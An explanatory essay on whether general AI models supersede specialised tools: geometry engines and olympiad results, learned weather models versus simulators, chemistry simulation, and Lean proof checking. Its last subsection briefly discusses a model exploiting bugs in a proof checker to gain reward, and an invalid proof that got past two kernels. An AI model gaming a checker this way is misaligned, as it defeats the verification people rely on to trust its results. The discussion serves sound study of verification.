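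Duan and colleagues also built a larger set of 409 olympiad problems, which users of a mathematics platform rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each method solved.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
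| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| All | 409 | 43.3 | 49.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |

AlphaGeometry might have scored higher with its original settings. To fit the time limit, the researchers had it keep 16 candidate lines of search at a time instead of 512.

Choosing points by looking for coincidences helped far more than making extra attempts. With random points, four times as many attempts raised the score from 49.9% to 53.3%, while choosing points by coincidence raised it to 64.3% with no extra attempts. The idea that coincidences are worth investigating comes from human knowledge of geometry, so here built-in knowledge beat a modest increase in computation. Sutton would expect this advantage to fade as computation grows, but at the two hardest levels, where the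 heuristics solved few problems, the random method gained almost nothing from the extra attempts.

### Exhaustive deduction, sampled points

HAGeo meets the conditions for exhaustive search only when it works from a given set of points, where its engine derives every statement that its rules allow. The points themselves are sampled from an enormous number of possibilities. If each of the six additions had 100 candidates, there would be a trillion possible sequences, and 4,096 attempts would cover a tiny fraction of them. Unlike the completed search that settled whether checkers is a draw, a failed HAGeo run leaves open whether different points would give a proof.

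Sampling works here because many different additions can lead to a proof and a bad suggestion only wastes time. If its rules and code are correct, the engine will not derive a false statement from a useless point. Sampling works less well when a proof needs a long series of additions. AlphaGeometry2 solved one problem shortlisted for the 2009 contest by adding 13 points, most of which a person would be unlikely to try. HAGeo makes only six additions in each attempt.

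Before either engine can start, a person or a general model has to translate the problem from ordinary language into the engine's language. Duan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. It could express only about half of the problems as constructions, and fewer than 20% passed an automatic numerical check. The researchers corrected the rest by hand where the language allowed it. Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini, which translated 33 of 44 IMO problems when they combined five attempts at each. The two studies used different problems and languages, so the figures don't measure progress between the models. HAGeo's and AlphaGeometry2's solving times of seconds exclude translation, which takes judgement and which the models often got wrong.

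### From translated problems to natural language

Besides geometry, the IMO sets problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. At the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 for geometry and AlphaProof for the other problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, with proof steps in place of moves. Its 3-billion-parameter network estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, whereas AlphaZero's estimates who is winning. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof generates many variations and trains on those before trying the original again.

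AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard. However, experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

A year later, an experimental version of Google's general model Gemini, in a mode called Deep Think, scored 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators graded the proofs as they would a student's and gave five of the six full marks. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35.

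Luong and Lockhart prepared Gemini for the contest by giving it a collection of high-quality solutions and general hints on approaching IMO problems, and by training it further on theorem-proving data. Gemini also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. This is still a form of search, but it happens in the model's own text instead of in a geometry engine or Lean.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about new abilities. On a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, the five problems the models solved rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 rated 40. No problem in 2025 fell between 25 and 50, so the contest could not show whether general models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems. Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs,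 solved the same five problems, so specialised methods had not fallen behind.

Epoch AI does credit the general models with reliability, since they produced five complete proofs with only one submission each. It also describes a problem they solved despite weak spatial intuition, about lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion. This fits a result from Chervonyi and colleagues, who found that giving one of their networks an image of the diagram did not help it solve more IMO problems on its own.

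### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, several general models solved all six problems. The best-documented case is Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave it no tools, asked for a rigorous proof for each problem and allowed up to 256,000 tokens of output. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three other models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance by its place in the order, and gave all six full marks. One of the original 24 attempts had run out of tokens, so Anthropic replaced it with an attempt at a lower reasoning setting.

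This is a clear case of internal execution, since the model wrote every deduction itself. Its training data ended in May, two months before the contest, so it could not have memorised the solutions. The grading is less independent than in 2025, because Anthropic chose both the panel and the experts.

The Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, had its model's solutions graded independently. It told the news agency AFP that it had submitted them to the IMO's organisers and that the rules prohibited human intervention. The model, dots-note-3.0, received a perfect 42 points. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that it is the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Xiaohongshu's result was graded more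 rigorously than Anthropic's, but a ban on human help does not rule out the use of programs, so Anthropic's test is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

Tools also add little to Opus 5's results on some more advanced mathematics. Anthropic reports that the model scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on 49 questions drawn from June 2026 research papers. These questions ask for a final answer instead of a proof, and many may need little calculation. Still, the 0.5-point gap is far smaller than those Koplow and colleagues found on long computations.

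### What the proofs cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of their olympiad results, but Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gives prices for the 2026 problems. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models with only a tool for submitting the answer. The table lists four of them alongside the earlier results.

| System | Contest | Points out of 42 | Time or price for the contest |
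|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 | 2024 | 28 | Two to three days |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | Within the students' time limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 30 | $0.12 |

Cline's scores are somewhat generous. Other models graded the proofs, and Cline took each model's best result on each problem from several attempts. The price, however, covers only one run. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished one point above the gold-medal threshold of 29, so it might well miss the medal in a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is less doubtful because other groups reproduced it.

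Even so, the cost per problem has fallen greatly since 2024. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof's training on variations could use hundreds of TPU-days per problem, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 100 TPU-days cost $4,800. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 54 cents per problem. These figures exclude the cost of training either system beforehand. AlphaProof's main training phase alone used about 80,000 TPU-days.

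In geometry, the engine is still cheap to run. AlphaGeometry used four GPUs per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 CPU workers, while HAGeo needed only a single 64-core machine. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests in under 20 seconds each. If such a machine costs $3 an hour, each problem cost less than two cents, about a thirtieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's average. But DeepSeek V4 Flash also averaged two cents per problem, although it fully solved only three of the six. The HAGeo estimate also excludes the translation, which could cost more than the proof if a person has to correct it. The engine's cost advantage is therefore much smaller than a calculator's advantage over written multiplication.

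### Why the general models overtook the engines

The specialised systems were limited mainly by what they could express. Of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 did not solve, six involved inequalities or an unlimited number of points, which its language could not express, so more computation would not have helped. The other two called for advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacked. Chervonyi and colleagues think the engine could in theory prove them without these techniques, but the proofs would be longer and need more extra points. These limits match Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge helps at first and later holds a system back. A general model can attempt every problem in the contest as written and use any technique it has learned.

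The change was also quick. In early 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues tested whether their networks could write entire geometry proofs without the symbolic engine. Most of the steps were valid, but none of the proofs was complete. They concluded that tools would remain essential until models became faster and stopped making things up. Gemini Deep Think wrote a full proof of that summer's Olympiad geometry problem without an engine.

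Engines may still have contributed to this success through training. A symbolic engine can generate hundreds of millions of correct proofs, and Lean can check a model's attempts as it learns. Developers seldom disclose how much of this data their general models receive, so it is unclear how much of the models' reasoning was learned from human writing and how much from the output of exact programs. If much of it was learned from programs, developers still need the engines for training, even though the trained models no longer call them.

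The results also don't show which approach is stronger on the hardest geometry. The IMO set only 45 geometry problems in 25 years, or one or two per contest. Older problems are a poor test of recent general models because their solutions are widely available online. This doesn't affect HAGeo, which doesn't learn from examples. A fair comparison would need a large set of new, difficult geometry problems. General models would solve them in ordinary language, and one of those models would translate them for HAGeo, so that HAGeo's score and cost reflected any translation mistakes.

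## Physical simulation and the learned models that replace it

A geometry engine with correct rules and code never derives a false statement. A weather simulator is also deterministic, but its forecasts only approximate what the atmosphere will do. Its rules are therefore not exact enough for exhaustive search, and a learned model can be more accurate than the simulator it replaces. Learned models already forecast the weather more accurately than simulators on most measures.

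### How a numerical simulator works

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each. Together these numbers form the state, x. Equations for the movement of air, heat and water give its rate of change, F(x), and the program moves the state forward by a short time Δt:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt × F(x(t)).

If the air in a cell is warming by 0.6°C an hour, a 90-second step adds 0.015°C. The program then works out new rates from the new state and repeats.

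With a simple numerical scheme, a weather simulation can become unstable if air crosses more than one grid cell in a single time step. With cells 9 km wide and a wind of 100 metres per second, the longest safe step is 90 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes 9,600 steps. More elaborate schemes allow longer steps. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and halves the longest safe step, so the forecast takes eight times as much computation.

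The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It divides the atmosphere into more than 800 million cells, each about 9 km wide, arranged in 137 levels (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so programmers add formulas that estimate the average effect of clouds, rain and radiation within each cell, then adjust the formulas to fit past weather. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) notes that people still do this tuning by hand and that many errors persist.

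The starting state is uncertain too, because instruments don't measure every cell. Forecasting centres estimate it by combining observations with an earlier short forecast, and call the result an analysis. Small mistakes in the analysis grow quickly, so centres run an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 predict rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

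### Learning from reconstructed weather

A learned forecaster needs a complete record of past weather, but past measurements have gaps. Most developers use ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere over several decades. ECMWF made it by fitting a physical model to old observations, so the training data are partly the output of a simulator.

The network receives the present state, and often an earlier one, and predicts the change over the next few hours. With six-hour steps, the general form that Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, give for such models becomes

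x̂(t + 6 h) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − 6 h)),

where f is the network and x̂ is its prediction. Training adjusts f until its predictions are close to what ERA5 contains. For a ten-day forecast, software feeds the output back in as the next input 40 times.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was one of the first learned weather models to rival ECMWF's best single forecast. Kochkov and colleagues counted 5,417 lines of code in GraphCast and 376,578 in an American physical model of the atmosphere. GraphCast's developers left out the equations of motion and trained the network to learn regularities from data, much as Sutton recommends.

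Early weather models such as GraphCast learned to minimise squared error, which produces blurred forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 10°C or 20°C, with equal probability. A forecast of 15°C has an average squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 10°C or 20°C averages 50. Training therefore favours 15°C, which will not occur. The same averaging makes storms too weak in the forecast when their position is uncertain.

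Newer models produce ensembles instead. GenCast, from Google DeepMind (2024), starts with random noise and refines it into a possible weather state, and different noise gives a different forecast. ECMWF's learned ensemble uses another method, which scores several forecasts together. For two forecasts a and b and an outcome y, a common version of the score is

½ (|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½ |a − b|,

where lower is better. The first part penalises errors, and the second rewards forecasts for differing. In the temperature example, two forecasts of 15°C score 5. Two independent forecasts that are each equally likely to be 10°C or 20°C score 2.5 on average, so the network no longer gains by blurring.

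### The European centre's two systems

ECMWF now runs the learned Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside the IFS. A version that makes a single forecast entered service in February 2025, and the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes the ensemble model as a network of 229 million parameters with a resolution of about 30 km. It was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and the centre's own analyses from 2016 to 2023.

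The table combines ECMWF's assessment for 2025, from Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, with Kocsis and Baran's independent study of wind.

| Forecast | More accurate system | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Most variables, medium range | AIFS | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow, medium range | AIFS | About 10%, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
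| Position of tropical cyclones | AIFS | Substantial |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | IFS | AIFS makes storms too weak |
| Wind near the ground, at weather stations | IFS | Substantial at every lead time before correction |

The evidence conflicts on whether AIFS or the IFS forecasts wind better. ECMWF's advisory committee found AIFS better, especially over Europe, with larger benefits over flat land. Kocsis and Baran compared the two ensembles at 9,246 stations worldwide between July and November 2025 and found the IFS clearly better. But when they statistically corrected both systems using recent forecasts and observations, most of the difference disappeared, and the IFS kept a significant lead mainly at short range. Much of the learned model's error was therefore systematic. Some of it may arise because a grid cell 30 km wide cannot represent a valley or a ridge.

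AIFS produces forecasts about ten times as fast as the IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. But AIFS also calculates much less. Its cells are over three times as wide and it has 13 levels instead of 137, so the IFS updates more than 100 times as many cells. Beucler and colleagues explain that learned models save time by calculating only the variables users want, at the resolution they want, in longer time steps. This helps someone who needs tomorrow's temperature but not the wind in a particular valley.

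The figures for running learned weather models also leave out training. TechSpot reports that the learned model from NOAA, the US weather agency, uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical counterpart for a 16-day forecast, and that NOAA's energy figures do not count training. A centre that issues forecasts four times a day can spread the computation used for training over thousands of runs. A network that replaces a weather simulator does far less computation than the original program because the simulator requires so much. A language model that multiplies numbers in its own text does not save computation in this way.

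AIFS, the winner here, is a specialised model. It cannot read a question or write a sentence, and it has far fewer parameters than a leading language model. A general model still has to call a forecasting system to get a forecast for Lausanne, partly because it lacks data on the current state of the atmosphere. Learning has replaced much of the human knowledge inside the tool, as it did in Stockfish, but the tool remains separate from the general model.

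### Keeping some of the equations

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues built at Google, keeps the equations for large-scale motion and learns the rest. At each step, an ordinary solver calculates how wind, heat and moisture move between cells. A neural network processes one vertical column of air at a time and estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and rain, which older models handle with hand-tuned formulas. The program adds the two results and moves to the next step.

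In earlier hybrids, the network was trained separately and then inserted into a simulator, where small errors could build up until the simulation drifted or became unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a solver that allows a forecast error to be traced back through hundreds of steps to the network's parameters during training. They began with six-hour forecasts and gradually extended them to five days. The network thus learned to account for how its output would affect the later simulation.

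NeuralGCM matched the best learned models of 2023 at forecasts of one to ten days, and its ensemble version had lower errors than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all the variables and lead times tested. Its forecasts were sharper than GraphCast's but not as sharp as those of ECMWF's physical model. The researchers also tested versions of NeuralGCM and GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 against the weather of the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This suggests that NeuralGCM's physical equations helped it handle changed conditions, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

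A simpler hybrid runs both kinds of model and pools the forecasts. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes an ensemble of 31 learned and 31 physical forecasts that consistently does better than either set alone. Some of the gain may come from having twice as many forecasts, and some may come from the two models making different mistakes. If their mistakes do differ, a centre that dropped its physical model would lose some accuracy even if the learned model were better on average.

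### Weather that breaks records

Physical equations still apply on the hottest day in history, but a neural network has no day that hot in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether this affects forecasts. They took local monthly records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 and identified where and when these were broken in 2018 and 2020. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

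GraphCast and two other learned models generally beat ECMWF's physical forecast over the whole year, but did worse than it on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

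However, these models all predict something close to an average, which will look too low on days chosen because they turned out hot. Suppose the record is 40°C and the possible temperatures for tomorrow follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. Tomorrow will exceed the record about 2.3% of the time. When it does, a forecast of 38°C will be more than two degrees too low, even though that forecast has the lowest expected squared error. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared cases selected because both forecasts exceeded the record, rather than because the observation did. The physical model still did better.

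Zhang later co-authored *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking of the models depends on the measure. The physical model tended to do better when only observed records counted, and the learned models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The learned models missed more records, while the physical model predicted more that never happened. Neither approach to scoring is neutral. One of the scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious forecasts.

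Comparing ensembles avoids much of this difficulty, because both systems then give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and Google's later WeatherNext 2 with the IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The gap was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were above every learned forecast and 62–63% were above every physical one.

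A simple statistical correction brought the IFS's misses down to 9–16%, so forecasters would gain less by switching than the raw figures suggest. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records and scored worse overall on extremes than the learned models. The study also covers only one variable in one year and an older, coarser version of the IFS ensemble.

The results also depend on which dataset counts as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, which developers had used to fine-tune both learned models. Against ERA5, the same models lost most of their lead. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, came first against ERA5 in 2020 but last against the operational analysis. The station results are more persuasive because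 neither learned model trained directly on station observations.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four learned ensembles predicted temperatures and winds far past the old records. For heat, their lead over the IFS grew as the margin over the old record increased, partly because the IFS predicted too many extreme records. Their lead shrank for wind. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined tropical cyclones from 2025. The network design behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the IFS in about 90% of 41 cases, but it underestimated peak winds, while the IFS's peak winds were within 10% of the reference on average.

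The objection about extrapolation therefore no longer applies to the leading learned ensembles for heat, but it still does for violent winds. This may be partly due to the training data, since ERA5 makes cyclones too weak. Zhang and colleagues suggest using physical models to generate plausible extremes and adding them to the training data. They cite earlier work in which a learned model's cyclone forecasts improved substantially once its training data included such storms.

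### Wagen's case for simulators in chemistry

In weather forecasting, a specialised network competes with a simulator. In chemistry, the question is whether a general language model could do without either. Corin Wagen (2026), in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, argues that scientific agents should keep using tools indefinitely. He builds simulation software for chemistry and materials science at Rowan, whose customers include firms that make AI agents, and he admits that this biases him.

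Wagen disagrees with the idea that AI will write its own scientific tools and simulators, and with the idea that it will reason from first principles and need no simulator. He says that people rarely state these views openly, and he names no one who holds them. He gives four reasons for disagreeing.

Wagen's first argument is that tools store expertise. His example is a molecular dynamics simulation, which calculates how the atoms of a protein and a drug molecule move. An agent starting from a file of the protein's structure has to add missing hydrogen atoms, choose formulas for the forces, and decide how long to run the simulation and how often to repeat it. Wagen grants that current models can often work all this out, but doing so takes time and tokens, and a ready-made tool has these decisions built in. This is a good reason to have a tool but a weaker reason for people to write it, since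 an agent that has found a working set-up could save it as a program and reuse it.

Tools can also check a model's reasoning. Language models mostly handle molecules as text, so they have difficulty judging whether a molecule fits into a protein's pocket. Docking software tries to place the molecule in the pocket and scores the fit. Wagen writes that an agent will learn from a docking run whether its guess is true, but he adds in a footnote that docking is fairly good at detecting molecules that are too big and poor at predicting how strongly a molecule binds.

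A simulator can correct a model only on questions where the simulator is more reliable. For example, an agent that proposes 200 molecules can reasonably use docking to discard the ones that are too bulky. But docking scores don't measure binding strength well, so the molecule with the best score may not be the strongest binder.

Wagen's third argument is that tools are cheaper to run, but his example partly counts against him because it shows a general model absorbing some of the work of a specialised tool. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, atoms in a magnetic field respond to radio waves at frequencies that depend on their surroundings. Chemists use the shifts in these frequencies to identify molecules, and programs such as ChemDraw and MNova predict the shifts. Wagen reports that Claude now predicts them about as accurately as these programs, or better.

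Wagen replies that these two programs are far from the state of the art and that he is "pretty sure" modern prediction models would easily beat Claude, though he gives no figures. He would rather have the agent call a fast NMR model and save its own effort for working backwards from a spectrum to a structure. Early readers objected that Claude could also improve with more NMR data. Wagen answers that refitting a small model is easier, as many drug companies do every week, but concedes that this may change. The small model he prefers could itself be a neural network, so this part of his case supports specialised models over general ones but doesn't support equations over learning. The saving would be greatest for a company that screens many thousands of molecules, since even a single call uses tokens.

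Finally, tool calls leave a record. Some drug companies already run every molecule their chemists design through the same set of simulations, so an agent that uses those simulations is easy to compare with the chemists. If the agent's results get worse, someone can look up which calculations it ran and repeat them. The record would still be useful for this even if the model became as accurate as the tools. But it shows only what the agent calculated, and models sometimes ignore the results of their calls.

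Wagen's essay explains why simulation tools might help agents, but it does not measure how much, because it does not compare agents with and without them. A direct test would give one agent the same budget with docking and NMR software, with only a programming language, and with no tools. Researchers would then check the predictions against laboratory measurements to see which were best. The condition with only a programming language would matter most, because Wagen says least about agents that write their own simulators.

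### When data beat equations

A learned model is most likely to replace a simulator when records of similar cases are plentiful, the simulator makes errors that those records can correct, and users need only a few of the quantities it calculates. Medium-range weather forecasting meets all three conditions. Predicting NMR shifts may too, since laboratories can keep adding measured spectra. A calculator does not meet the second condition because it is exact.

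A learned model may still depend on the simulator it outperforms. AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS's analysis, and ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of the IFS for spring 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the existing AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when it started from the new analysis. The upgrade had changed how the IFS represents sea ice and the exchange between ocean and air, and AIFS had been trained on the old version. ECMWF retrained AIFS with five months of data from the new system, which removed most of the added error. However, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, still found errors about 30% larger in parts of the Arctic when they measured forecasts against the new analysis.

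Beucler and colleagues conclude that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". Some newer systems, such as Aardvark Weather, forecast directly from observations instead of starting from an analysis. This may reduce the dependence on dynamical modeling, although Beucler and colleagues point out that the observational products these systems use also incorporate physical modeling.

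The need for equations is greater in climate research, which predicts how the weather's statistics would change under conditions that have never occurred. In the historical record, greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use all changed together, so a network trained only on that record may be unable to separate their effects. With a simulator, researchers can double the carbon dioxide and hold everything else fixed. NeuralGCM tracked global temperature over several decades, but the researchers supplied the observed sea surface temperatures, which already contain much of the warming. Researchers can train a network on simulations of a warmer world to get answers faster, but it will also learn the simulator's errors, and there are no observations of that world to correct them.

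## Whether checking can move inside the model

Forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather within days, but no later event shows whether a new proof is correct, so someone has to check the reasoning.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A solver may need a long search to schedule the university's 200 exams, but a short program can check a finished timetable by going through each student's exams once and looking for clashes. Such a program, called a checker, decides whether a proposed answer is correct, and it works the same way whether the answer came from a solver, a model or a guess. A model could therefore take over finding answers entirely and still leave checking them to a program.

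### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can have a program check a proof if they write it in a formal language. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software for this is a proof assistant, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Here is a short theorem in Lean:

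```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n), which means the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line proves this by replacing a with 2m and b with 2n, then using a library theorem called `Nat.mul_add` to multiply out 2(m + n), which leaves 2m + 2n on both sides.

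Lean expands that line into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. The kernel treats every proof as an object whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if P, then Q" works like a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The kernel checks that every function receives an input of the right type and that the type of the final result is the theorem's statement. Mistakes in the software that expands the proof can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever that software produces.

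New proofs can cite any result in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems. Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

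### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that every zero of ζ other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude worked out much of the argument, including parts that relied on mathematics Alpöge had not mastered. A version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, so he published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

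No one could have read that in a day, but programs could check it. The table shows some of the results from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Listing the assumptions behind the theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Rechecking every file with Lean's official kernel | All accepted |
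| nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a kernel that has itself been proved correct | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Comparing the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | The same statement |

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, which also confirmed the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six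 kernels on it, and all accepted it.

Checking a proof by reading it can be slow. On the day Alpöge's proof was announced, Ravi Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Alessandro Masullo had a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, found without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been examining it for months, but Vakil could say only that it looked good so far.

The kernels checked Alpöge's proof but contributed no ideas to it, and their output does not explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before they could follow it. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with the help of several models. Its second draft, dated November 22, had 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

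### Shared blind spots

The case for an external checker depends largely on its making different mistakes from the model. The chance that an error gets through is

chance that the model errs × chance that the reviewer misses the error.

If the model errs in 5% of its answers and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of answers contain an undetected error. But that 10% miss rate may have been measured on other people's errors. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the model could miss all of the model's errors, and the rate of undetected errors would be 5%, the same as with no reviewer.

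Different models miss some of the same errors. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three open models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had already marked. The experts had failed 659 of them. The published scores imply that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly passed about 63 of these, GPT-OSS-120B about 120 and Gemma 4 31B about 183. If the models' mistakes were independent, all three would have passed only about three of the same failed proofs. They actually passed about 45. The experts may have marked some of these too harshly, and subtle errors are harder for any grader to notice. Even so, requiring all three models to agree removed fewer than a third of DeepSeek's wrong passes.

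Proof checkers can fail together too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of another checker, nanoda, both accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The nanoda bug had already been fixed in the current version. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. Separate programs therefore give less protection if one is modelled on the other.

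Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every bug the AI found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker helps in ordinary use.

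The calculation above treats errors as accidents, so deliberate searches for bugs also undermine it. A model rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof would be rewarded for exploiting a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean unless someone asked it to. He nonetheless built con-leche, a kernel intended never to accept a false proof.

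Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its correctness under Breitner's supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause a wrong verdict. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

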